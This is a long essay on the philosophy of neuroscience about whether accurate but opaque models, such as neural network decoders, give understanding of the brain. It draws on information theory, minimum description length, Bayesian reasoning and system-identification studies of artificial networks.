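Chirimuuta argues that models of what neurons compute provide less understanding as they become more accurate. The main example is decoding movement. A brain–machine interface records from neurons in the motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement, and a program called a decoder turns their activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm.

In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner introduced a decoder called the population vector. It treats each neuron as having a preferred direction, for which it fires fastest. The predicted movement is

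movement = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

where each d is an arrow of length one pointing in a neuron's preferred direction, and each w is the amount by which that neuron's firing exceeds its usual rate. Suppose that a neuron preferring "down" fires 10 spikes per second above its usual rate, and one preferring "left" fires 4 above. The predicted movement is downwards, about 22 degrees to the left of vertical. Nobody needs to work out the angle to see that faster firing by the second neuron would swing the movement further left.

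The population vector rests on two false assumptions: that a typical neuron's firing falls off as the cosine of the angle between the intended movement and the neuron's preferred direction, and that preferred directions are spread evenly across neurons. Neuroscientists still used it for nearly three decades, partly because users steering a cursor in real time can compensate for the bias from uneven directions. Later decoders used the Kalman filter, which combines the neural signal with a running estimate of where the movement is heading. This makes the output smoother, but the filter still relies on a linear relation between firing and movement.

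In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, to do the same job without explicit assumptions about what the neurons represent. The user's cursor reached its targets sooner with this decoder than with a Kalman filter. Sussillo's group reported in 2016 that a decoder of this kind was also less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. But its builders could not say, even roughly, how the firing rates related to the speed of the intended movement.

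Chirimuuta attributes the intelligibility of the older models to four properties. They come with a picture of how neurons might be wired to produce the responses; they rest on stated assumptions about what the neurons encode; they are mostly linear, so a change in the input has a proportionate effect; and their equations are explicit. The philosopher Kathleen Creel calls the last property functional transparency. The network lacks all four, and Chirimuuta thinks this results from how it predicts well. It can approximate a complicated nonlinear relation that the simple models miss, but it stores that relation in its weights, where nobody can compare it with a theory or turn it into a wiring diagram.

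Theorists can also use the older models to explain why neurons in the visual cortex compute one function rather than another. Because these models specify the function, a theorist can show that it would encode natural scenes efficiently, and several of the models come with an argument of this sort. Theorists cannot use the network this way because, although it predicts a neuron's responses, they do not know which function to ask about.

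Chirimuuta accepts that better tools may help researchers extract more from trained networks, but thinks that even fully written-out equations would not solve the problem. The equations would still be nonlinear and have far more terms than the older models, so a neuroscientist could not look at them and sense what a change in one variable would do.

Chirimuuta limits the argument to cases where the target's behaviour depends on many things in a nonlinear way and scientists want to predict it outside simplified laboratory conditions. Elsewhere, the same model can be both accurate and intelligible. Even in visual neuroscience, one of the two main examples, the difference in accuracy may be smaller than Chirimuuta suggests. Chirimuuta says networks have solved the problem of predicting responses to natural images, and cites Cadena and colleagues' work on the primary visual cortex. In that work,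 the best network missed almost half of the explainable variance and was only slightly more accurate than the stripe detectors.

### Understanding a model and understanding with it

Crook and Kästner think that Chirimuuta confuses how easily people can understand a model with how much the model helps them understand its target. They grant that a simple model is easier to understand. But scientists want to understand the brain, and a model that takes years of work to understand may help them understand the brain better than one they grasp immediately. On Crook and Kästner's account, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene in it or say how to.

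Crook and Kästner imagine two modellers, Bob and Alice, who want to predict a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob adds up two predictors and always gets the sum right. Alice's model includes all five factors, each with a weight, but she sometimes mixes up the weights of four and always leaves out the fifth. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each factor is 10 and the right weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The true answer is 27. Alice gets 26 when she doesn't mix up the weights, and Bob gets 20. Alice makes better predictions even though she only partly understands her model and Bob completely understands his. Other things being equal, Crook and Kästner say, her model has given her a better understanding of the phenomenon.

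This refutes a strong version of premise 3, on which people must understand a model completely before it can teach them anything. It is less effective against Chirimuuta's point about networks with all their equations written out. Alice has a linear model with five terms, so she can leave one out without affecting the others and still get most of the answer. In a nonlinear model with a million terms, the effect of each term may depend on many of the others, and someone who understood 80% of them might have no idea what the model would do. Alice also does her sums in her head, which nobody can do with a large network. Running the network on a computer doesn't help meet de Regt's test, which is about what people can foresee without exact calculation.

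Crook and Kästner have a better reply when they turn from single models to whole fields. Scientists usually draw on a shared stock of models, diagrams, data and written accounts, each of which limits how they can interpret the others. A laboratory can use the recurrent network to steer a robotic arm and the population vector to think about the motor cortex. So even if every model is either accurate or intelligible, neuroscientists as a group may not have to give up one for the other. Chirimuuta does not really deny this. She ends by asking whether science should keep a place for intelligible models that predict less well, and Crook and Kästner would presumably say that it should.

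They also describe research in which people learned something from networks whose equations nobody had written out. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues tested whether short-term changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, help the brain to hold something in mind for a few seconds. They trained recurrent networks with and without such changes. Both kinds could remember an item despite distractions, but the networks with changing synapses performed better when the researchers removed connections. Their activity also looked more like recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory. These results give some support to the idea that the brain also uses short-term synaptic changes to hold information.

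The researchers needed to know how they had made the two kinds of network differ, but not how either kind stored the item. A complex network may also have parts that are simple to describe, as when researchers summed up in a few sentences how more than 50,000 parameters of one image classifier detect curves. Chirimuuta's claim that a written-out network must stay unintelligible is therefore too strong for some parts of networks, though it may well be true of whole ones. Crook and Kästner themselves say that whether scientists will gain deeper understanding from complex models is an empirical question.

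### Link uncertainty

Sullivan rejects premise 3 for a different reason. Sullivan argues that when a machine learning model does not help people understand a phenomenon, it is usually because they lack evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, a problem Sullivan calls "link uncertainty". On this view, a model whose workings are obscure can still give understanding if the link is well supported, and transparency cannot make up for a lack of evidence.

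The economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model is an example of a transparent model. Counters of two colours stand for households of two ethnic groups, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if every household would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, the board soon becomes segregated. Anyone can follow the rules, whether the model is run with counters or on a computer. But the model alone does not show why any real city is segregated. To show that, researchers need evidence that people actually move for this reason. Without it, they have what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, reports that Sullivan likens machine learning models to toy models of this kind.

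The link differs between two medical networks. Deep patient uses hospital records to predict a wide range of illnesses, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, more accurately than its competitors, but doctors have little independent evidence about how the patterns it uses relate to the causes of those illnesses. The other network classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or not. Doctors already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they have a much better idea of what this network's success means. Sullivan argues that the skin network therefore gives more understanding, although both networks are opaque.

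The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that the evidence about links does not show that opacity is harmless. They also reject Sullivan's comparison with the factorial program, since people know which function that program computes. This is not so for a network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such images, about 10²³⁶, and nobody has a rule that gives the right digit for all of them. People know the right answers only for the images they have labelled, and they can find out what the trained network computes only by running it. Schelling's model is also a poor comparison, because he chose its rules himself, whereas a network's rules come from training.

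Räz and Beisbart mainly object that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They agree that an opaque network can make accurate predictions, suggest how something might come about, and help researchers find questions worth investigating. It can also give people some understanding of a subject by revealing correlations in it. But they argue that to understand why a phenomenon occurs, people need something close to its actual explanation. To get that from a network, they have to know why it succeeds, because it may be right for the wrong reasons.

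A well-known case shows the danger of relying on a model that nobody can read. Researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model used readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But using the rule to decide whom to send home could have killed patients. Although a neural network was the most accurate model, Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recommended against using it because it might have learned the same rule and others like it that nobody could see.

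Sullivan could reply that this is link uncertainty, since the problem is how the model relates to patients. Räz and Beisbart anticipate this reply and argue that discovering which features a network relies on means learning about the network itself, so people cannot reduce link uncertainty without coming to understand the model better.

Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about this, but their point may weaken Sullivan's position less than they think. Suppose the skin network had learned to recognise the rulers that doctors sometimes place beside suspicious moles. To learn about melanoma from it, a doctor has to know whether it is responding to the mole or the ruler, but not what any particular weight does. In a later summary of the argument, Sullivan similarly says that the higher-level features the model relies on matter, but its inner details do not. Both sides can therefore accept a weaker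 form of premise 3, that people must know what the model is responding to, but they disagree about whether researchers usually know this. Sullivan thinks it is often enough to know how a model was trained and tested and to use methods that highlight the influential parts of an image. Räz and Beisbart point out that those methods describe one image at a time, and that some widely used ones fail basic checks of whether their results depend on the trained network at all.

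Sullivan has since accepted, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that the more harm a mistake could do, the more transparent a model must be. This explains why the pneumonia model needs more transparency than, say, one that sorts galaxies by shape.

Scientists can also learn facts from an opaque model without understanding much. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss the radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. The telescopes sample the incoming radio waves so sparsely that very different images fit the same data, and astronomers need algorithms to choose among them. Analysis is slow, and the image released in 2019 came from observations made in 2017. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust an opaque network to do this work faster, provided that other methods independently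 check its results. People trusted microscopes on similar grounds before they had a full theory of how lenses work. Neuroscientists could likewise use an opaque predictor as an instrument, for instance to choose which pictures to show an animal next. What they learned from the animal's responses could later help to explain those responses, and they could learn it without understanding the predictor. Premise 3 is about the understanding a model gives, so it allows this kind of use.

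### Explanations that nobody can follow

Some scientists think it is a mistake to demand intelligible models. In *Lost in translation*, the neurologists Parashkev Nachev, Geraint Rees and Richard Frackowiak defend million-parameter explanations by pointing to how large networks respond to damage. When researchers switch off some of a network's units, its performance usually declines gradually, and no single unit is critical. Each unit contributes only jointly with many others, and a different set could have produced the same result. If causes in the brain are spread out like this, a short list of the important ones will always be wrong.

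They add that brains probably differ too much for one simple account to fit everybody. The human genome can hold about 6 billion bits, but specifying a brain's connections would take about 100 trillion, nearly 17,000 times as much, on a cautious estimate of one bit per synapse. Most of the detail must therefore come from chance and learning, which differ from person to person. Even the circuit of about 30 neurons that drives the lobster's gut can produce the same rhythm with different settings in different animals.

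The argument is persuasive for a doctor choosing a treatment. If an opaque model is the best available guide to which drug will help a patient, the doctor would need a strong reason to ignore it, and nobody being able to explain its workings in plain language is not a strong enough reason. But predicting accurately does not make the model an explanation. Nachev and colleagues concede that incidental features may drive a model's predictions, just as they may produce a correlation. A model's million parameters might describe the actual causes in the brain or a different set of causes that would give the same predictions.

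Lillicrap and Kording use the same limit on the genome to argue for a different kind of research, and suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work before they ask how it works. If the genome holds so little, the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be fairly short, even though a description of the resulting brain would be long. They expect no short description of what an adult knows, because the world is full of arbitrary details that can't be derived from a formula, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them.

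Thompson distinguishes whether an explanation exists from whether anyone understands it. What scientists can understand changes with their training and tools, but whether an explanation is true does not. Thompson therefore thinks that science should aim above all at understanding phenomena, and that a theory's being hard to understand should count against it without ruling it out, much as ridge regression penalises large weights without forbidding them. A fixed preference for simple theories would be a poor guide to a complicated truth, because it would stay the same whether the truth was simple or not. Thompson still accepts that an explanation must be intelligible to have any impact, which is compatible with premise 3.

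The Transmitter's essay argues for insisting on short theories. People can work through a theory in their heads and apply it to new problems if it compresses many observations into a few variables. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and their account of how such neurons might build on one another later inspired the networks that engineers use for computer vision. Models of how people make simple decisions, first developed in studies of behaviour, later explained why some neurons in the parietal cortex fire faster and faster before a choice. By contrast, one network trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted them very well but had not learned the law of gravitation.

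The essay also appeals to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy's followers predicted the planets' positions for more than a thousand years using circles moving on circles. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) uses the same example to show that a false theory can predict well. According to the essay, Newton's replacement for this system was barely more accurate, but it covered orbits, falling apples and tides with a single law. The essay leaves out Johannes Kepler, who had replaced the circles with ellipses decades before Newton, making the theory simpler and its predictions much more accurate. In astronomy, then, a shorter theory improved both prediction and understanding, which is the opposite of Chirimuuta's trade-off.

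Whether neuroscientists can hope for a short description depends on what they are studying. The nerve impulse has one, and Lillicrap and Kording think the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns does too. They doubt that object recognition does. They contrast the brain with a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. Neurons are not interchangeable, since each may carry traces of what the animal has learned.

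People may still understand how a system came about even if no short description of the finished system exists. Grace Lindsay's *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes a proposal to characterise a network by its architecture, the goal of its training and its learning rule, and to treat the details of its computations as consequences of those three. Someone who knows them can explain, for instance, that a network has units that respond to fur because fur helps to tell animals apart, without having traced the connections that make the units respond. However, Lindsay notes that networks need very large sets of training photographs to match biological vision, and a description of how vision works is not short if it has to include all of ImageNet.

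## What a fitted model contains that its data do not

According to premise 4 of the duplication argument, everything a model holds about its target came from its data. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to prove it:

I(S;M) ≤ I(S;D)

Here S is whatever researchers do not yet know about the target system, D is the data they recorded from it, and M is the model they fitted to the data. I(S;D) is the mutual information between the system and the data, which is the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the system:

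I(S;D) = H(S) − H(S|D)

H(S) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the data, and H(S|D) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The inequality means that, on average, a person who has only the model cannot know more about the system than a person who has the data and works out everything that follows from them.

The inequality holds as long as the model depends on the system only through the data. Randomness in training does not break this condition. Random starting weights, for example, affect the finished model, but they are unrelated to the system and so cannot carry information about it. The model may also hold much less information than the data, since training usually discards a good deal, including much of the noise.

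Nobody disputes the inequality, but it applies to far more than neural networks. All the information about the squid's axon in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations also came from recordings and earlier experimenters' findings. If the inequality showed that a network adds no understanding to its recordings, it would show the same of those equations and of every other theory drawn from observations.

### Knowledge from other sources

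Modellers often break the condition on purpose, most commonly by training a network on other material first. The object-recognition network in the V1 comparison had learned its features from labelled photographs. Photographs can carry information about a monkey's visual cortex because that cortex evolved and developed to handle similar scenes. The labels can too, because they came from people, whose visual systems resemble a monkey's. Recordings from other animals can also help, as they did with the digital twins of mice. Centaur, a model of human choices, started as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. Modellers of the zebrafish brain can also build in the animal's known wiring.

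If E stands for all such sources, the inequality becomes

I(S;M) ≤ I(S;D,E)

The model can now contain more information about the system than the new recordings do, but never more than the recordings and the other sources combined.

A network's layout can also be one of these sources. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, an idea that engineers took partly from experiments on the visual cortex. A modeller who uses this layout to model V1 is relying on those experiments, even if every weight starts at a random value. If the engineers had picked the layout arbitrarily, it would carry no information about the brain but would still influence every prediction.

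### Six cases out of eight

Imagine a neuron that responds to three lamps. Each lamp is on or off, which makes eight possible displays, and the neuron either fires or stays silent for each. A rule that gives a response to every display can therefore take 2⁸ = 256 forms. An experimenter tries six of the displays and finds that the neuron stays silent when any one lamp is on alone and fires when any two are on. That leaves darkness and all three lamps together. Each observation halves the number of rules that fit, so four remain:

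| The neuron fires for | In darkness | With all three lamps on |
|---|---|---|
| exactly two lamps | Silent | Silent |
| two or more lamps | Silent | Fires |
| an even number of lamps | Fires | Silent |
| any number of lamps except one | Fires | Fires |

A table of the six observations has no entry for the other two displays. A model trained on the same observations gives an answer for all eight, so it must follow one of the four rules, and the data cannot have determined which. That depends on the model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others when several fit the data.

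Suppose the model adds up weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The only rule that then fits the six observations is "two or more lamps". Any two lamps make the model fire and no single lamp does, so each lamp must push it towards firing. A third lamp therefore cannot stop it, and it cannot fire in darkness. A model with a different design might fit the six observations just as well with the rule "an even number of lamps".

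Nilsson (1998), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, uses a similar example, also with six of the eight cases, to argue that useful learning is impossible without bias. A learner with no preference among rules can only memorise, because for any untried display, half of the rules that fit the data predict firing and half predict silence.

The example also shows how the inequality can hold for a model that covers more displays than its data. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, the experimenter had 8 bits of uncertainty, and the six observations removed 6 of them. The model's rule covers all eight displays but still holds only 6 bits about the neuron, because its predictions for the other two displays are guesses.

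An experimenter who already knew that the neuron adds up its inputs could predict its response to the untried displays, because only 104 of the 256 rules work that way and the six observations eliminate all but one of them. What people can learn from the data about untried displays therefore depends on what they knew beforehand. A model whose bias happens to suit the target will predict as well as if its builders had had that knowledge.

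The data do not show whether the model's rule for the neuron is correct, but the experimenter can test it by switching on all three lamps. If the neuron fires, "exactly two" and "an even number" are both wrong, and a test with all the lamps off will distinguish the other two rules. The new information comes from the neuron, although the model's prediction gave the experimenter something definite to check.

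*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with seven inputs, which make 128 cases. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the cases and tested them on the rest. About 18 billion billion rules fit any one training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half of the test cases right on average. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple. To find out why, the researchers set an untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. They measured a rule's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. Simple rules turned up far more often than complex ones, so the network was biased towards simple rules before it had been trained on any data.

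They then weakened this preference by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide, and the trained networks became significantly worse at predicting simple rules. Because the researchers changed the preference themselves, this is good evidence that it caused the earlier success. Both kinds of network predicted poorly when the true rule was very complex. A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner does better than any other when averaged over all possible rules.

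Success on held-out recordings therefore gives neuroscientists some evidence about the brain as well as the model. It suggests that the brain area's responses follow the sort of pattern the network favours, which the recordings used for fitting could not have established alone. This is consistent with the inequality because the evidence comes from the held-out responses, which played no part in the fitting.

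### Information that a limited reader can use

The inequality compares the model with a reader who can work out everything that follows from the data, which no real reader can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an army that intercepts encrypted messages. In the mathematical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power would reveal them, but they are nearly worthless to an analyst who cannot break the code. Decrypting them adds no mutual information, but it lets the analyst read the plans.

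Xu and colleagues measure this difference by specifying which methods of prediction a reader can use, a set they call V. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. If V includes every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the data can increase the result.

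A neuron that fires when exactly one of two lamps is on provides a small example. Write x₁ and x₂ for the lamps, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and suppose that all four displays are equally common. The lamps determine the response completely, yet a reader who can use only weighted sums gets nothing from them, because the best weighted sum predicts one half every time. Now give the reader a third column containing x₁ multiplied by x₂. The response is exactly

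x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

and the same reader predicts it perfectly. Anyone could have calculated the third column from the first two, so it contains no new information in the ordinary sense.

Linear readouts from networks to brains rely on the same effect. If V contains only linear predictors with errors of a fixed size, usable information is the amount of variance they explain. A network calculates its features from the picture alone, so the features cannot hold more information about a neuron's response than the picture does. In the V1 comparison, however, a readout from the object-recognition network's features captured about three times as much of the explainable variance as a single filter applied to the pixels, because the network had made more of the picture's information available to a simple readout. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes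 that the reverse can also happen, when a network's internal activity holds plenty of information about something but in such a tangled form that a linear readout can use little of it.

Critics of opaque models can fairly ask whether people can use the information too. That comparison measures what a regression program can do with thousands of columns, and a neuroscientist looking at the same columns may understand no more than before. To show that a model has made knowledge usable by people, researchers have to choose a V that describes what people can do, such as following a short rule or reading a diagram. This revives the argument from opacity in a form that researchers can test. They could give one group the data and another both the data and the model, and see which group predicts new cases better.

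Philosophers of mathematics have similarly argued about whether a proof adds anything to its axioms. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* quotes Carl Hempel's view that a proof never goes "one iota" beyond its assumptions, although its conclusion may be psychologically new. Jaakko Hintikka complained that this would make mathematics a kind of intellectual psychoanalysis, and called the problem "the scandal of deduction". He proposed measuring depth information, which deduction never increases, separately from surface information, which it sometimes increases. *The Scandal of Deduction* (2008) rejects this distinction as a way to measure what people gain from a proof, but agrees with Hintikka that standard information theory does not account for the gain.

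Limits on computation give a simpler account. Someone who has the number 8,051 already has its prime factors, 83 and 97, in the sense that the number determines them. But finding the factors takes longer than multiplying them, and nobody has a practical method for factoring suitably chosen thousand-digit numbers. Someone who learns the factors of such a number can do new things, such as read messages encrypted with it.

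The chess program AlphaZero shows how much computation can produce from very little. It was given the rules of chess and a learning procedure, both short, and no human games. By playing against itself it became stronger than any person, and what it had learned took megabytes to store. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about physics simulations, which turn structure that is only implicit in the equations into a form researchers can use. A digital twin's weights likewise determine its responses to a million new pictures, but nobody knows those responses until someone runs the twin on them.

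### Compression

A learner that has found a pattern can describe the data more briefly, so the saving in length measures how much structure it has found. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many zeros as ones, which is enough to shorten it to roughly 7,200 digits.

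The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that makes this total smallest:

total length = L(rule) + L(data given the rule)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the rule. The second is the number needed to write down the data using the rule, which mostly means recording where the rule goes wrong. A rule that memorises every data point makes the second term very small and the first very large, while a very crude rule does the opposite. The best rule is usually in between, so the principle also guards against overfitting.

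The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. In English, all four rules for the neuron with three lamps take only a few words. One of them would be shortest in a programming language with a built-in test for even numbers, and another in a language with a built-in threshold. Grünwald explains that the choice of general-purpose language matters little for very long sequences, because it changes the length by at most a fixed amount. With only six observations, however, that amount can determine which rule is shortest.

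Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a limit on computing time. Among the programs that finish within the limit, they choose the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the length of the data when encoded with it. The chosen program's length is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The length of the encoded data measures what still looks random to that learner. Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

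Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler of their two methods takes the network's prediction error on each example when it first appears in training, subtracts the error the fully trained network would make on that example, and adds up the differences. If the data are pure noise, the network never improves and the sum is near zero. The sum is also small if the pattern is trivial, because the network learns it almost at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time. This method is approximate and usually gives an estimate several times larger than their more rigorous one, but the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

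Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off in steps. Each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. The models made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and its epiplexity was by far the highest of the three. The programs that generated the three datasets were almost the same length, so the amount of structure a network finds can be very different from the amount that went into producing the data.

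Even the order of the data can affect how much structure a network extracts. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues gave networks records of chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Both versions held the same information, but networks that saw the final position first had the harder task and extracted more structure. After further training, these networks were no better than the others at chess puzzles, but significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues warn that extracting more structure does not guarantee better performance on any particular new task.

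### Short descriptions and causes

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises the principle as the view that the shortest description of a set of data best explains it. This cannot be right if an explanation has to describe causes, as Balmer's very short formula for hydrogen shows. Grünwald's example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Newton's law compresses the table well and can be used to calculate the time from the height or the height from the time. But the compressed table does not record that changing the height changes the time and not the other way round. Grünwald considers it an advantage that the principle makes sense whether or not any of the candidate rules is true, but this means it cannot be relied on to pick out the true one.

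Description length can still provide a clue to causes. Xu and colleagues note that several methods for discovering causes assume an effect is usually easier to predict from its cause than the cause is from its effect. Like any other inductive bias, this assumption comes from outside the data, and it can be wrong.

The automata are a clearer case, because their mechanism is known exactly. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network with too little computing time to work through every step can still predict fairly well if it learns to recognise these patterns and what happens when they meet. The patterns and their collisions take longer to describe than the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues found that estimated epiplexity rose as they allowed more computing, then dropped abruptly once a network that worked through the intermediate steps became the better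 choice. They think this network had probably learned the actual rule. With less computing than that, the best available model was accurate and contained a lot of real structure, but it did not describe the rule that sets each cell's next state.

A good predictor may even perform calculations that its target never does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel. To predict the murderer's name when it is revealed, a model has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer first and then written the clues. Finzi and colleagues reproduced a simple version of this. They generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and gave a network only part of the table. The network learned to use the part it had and to estimate the rest from the sequence. The program that produced the sequences had the full table,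 so it never estimated anything. If neuroscientists find a calculation in a network that predicts a brain, they therefore cannot assume that the brain performs it.

### Three readings of "beyond the data"

Whether a model adds anything beyond its data depends on whether "anything" means information, usable knowledge or explanation.

If premise 4 refers to information about the target, it is true of a model whose only source is its data, because such a model adds none. It is false of most models that neuroscientists now use, because pretraining, recordings from other animals and knowledge built into the design can all contribute information about the target.

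A model can add usable knowledge even if premise 4 is true, so the argument from information fails here. The rule "two or more lamps", for example, is easier to remember and apply than a list of responses. How much people gain from a particular model depends on whether they can extract what it has learned, which may take a lot of further work if the model is opaque.

Explaining a target's behaviour requires evidence about its causes. More information about the behaviour, or a more convenient description of it, is not enough. Suppose the experimenter tries the last two displays and confirms that the neuron fires for two or more lamps. The experimenter now knows how it responds to every display. But the neuron might add up signals from all three lamps, or three other cells might each detect one pair of lamps and make it fire. Both arrangements give the same eight responses, so the experimenter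 would have to look inside the circuit, or interfere with it, to find out which is right.

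## Why accurate prediction does not identify the mechanism

The responses of the neuron with three lamps fit two different circuits. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several theories equally well. The same problem arises when a network predicts a brain's responses, because the network's units and connections are usually not the only way to produce them.

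Some rival mechanisms give the same outputs only for the inputs tested so far. The rules "exactly two lamps" and "two or more lamps", for example, differ only when all three lamps are on. Other rivals, like the two circuits, give the same output for every possible input, so no record of inputs and outputs can separate them. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to interfere with the circuit. If the neuron adds up three signals, cutting the wire from one lamp stops it responding to either pair that includes that lamp. If it relies on pair detectors, the experimenter can find a cell whose removal stops it responding to only one of the three pairs.

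Researchers can still use predictive tests to eliminate candidate models, because a model that predicts badly despite having good data and all the relevant inputs has something wrong with it. How much they learn when a model passes depends on how many wrong models would have passed too.

### How much a successful prediction counts

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. If a model predicts well, the probability that it has the right mechanism becomes

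new probability = b × p / (b × p + (1 − b) × q)

where b is the probability before the test, p is the chance that a model with the right mechanism would predict well, and q is the chance that a model with a wrong mechanism would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that neuroscientists think there is a 10% chance that a brain area works the way their network does. They test how well the network predicts the area's responses to held-out photographs. A network with the right mechanism would do well with probability 0.95, since even a correct model can fail if the fitting goes badly. A network with a wrong mechanism would do well with probability 0.90, because flexible networks tend to predict such responses whatever their design. If the network does well, the probability that it has the right mechanism rises from 10% to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.81), or about 10.5%, so the neuroscientists have learned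 almost nothing about the mechanism.

Suppose they find a test that a right model would pass with probability p = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability q = 0.1. If the network passes, the probability that it is right rises from 10% to 50%. A right model is slightly less likely to pass this test than the photograph test, but passing it is much stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of p to q, which is 9 for this test and 1.06 for the photograph test.

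Testing the network on more photographs would help very little. Raising the probability to 50% would take 41 successes, each with a ratio of 1.06, even if the successes were independent. They would not be, because a wrong model that predicts one set of photographs well will probably predict the next set well for the same reason.

The rate at which wrong models predict well, q, is hard to estimate because it depends on all the wrong mechanisms, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can't measure this rate in a real brain because they don't know which models are wrong. Several groups have therefore studied artificial systems whose mechanisms they already knew.

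### Known networks in place of a brain

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used artificial networks in place of the brain to test whether the usual methods could identify a network's type. They took the activity of 3,000 units from each layer and treated the units as neurons. The six candidates were all image classifiers. Three were ordinary convolutional networks, and a fourth, CORnet-S, also had recurrent (feedback) connections. The fifth was a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from different patches of an image, and the sixth combined information across patches in another way.

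These conditions were much easier than those of a real experiment. The activity contained no noise, and one candidate always had the same design and training data as the target, usually with different starting weights. Han and colleagues first scored the candidates by ridge regression, as neuroscientists do with recordings from brains. The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers in three of the targets. When the target was a convolutional network called ResNet18, the best predictor was sometimes CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. Someone who relied on the score would have wrongly concluded that the target had them too. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study that argued for recurrent connections in the monkey's visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons better.

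They then tried a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are tables of the two networks' activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Each column is shifted to average zero, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when pairs of images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. Regression can give large weights to a few useful units in a candidate, but CKA compares the networks' activity without fitting any weights. It ranked the correct design first for all the targets, although some wrong designs scored nearly as high.

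CKA was less successful when no candidate had exactly the target's design, as would surely be the case with a brain. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets to test whether the scores could at least show if a target used convolution or attention. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. With CKA, they did not differ significantly for seven layers of one convolutional target and seven layers of the transformer target. With regression, they did not differ significantly for six layers of that convolutional target and one layer of the transformer. Anyone who tested only a few networks of each type could easily have picked the wrong type.

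The choice of images mattered too. Both methods were worst at identifying the target with the textures and noise that Brain-Score used for the early visual areas, and better with photographs or pictures of objects. Part of the difference may be due to the number of images, since there were only 135 textures and at least 3,000 images of every other kind.

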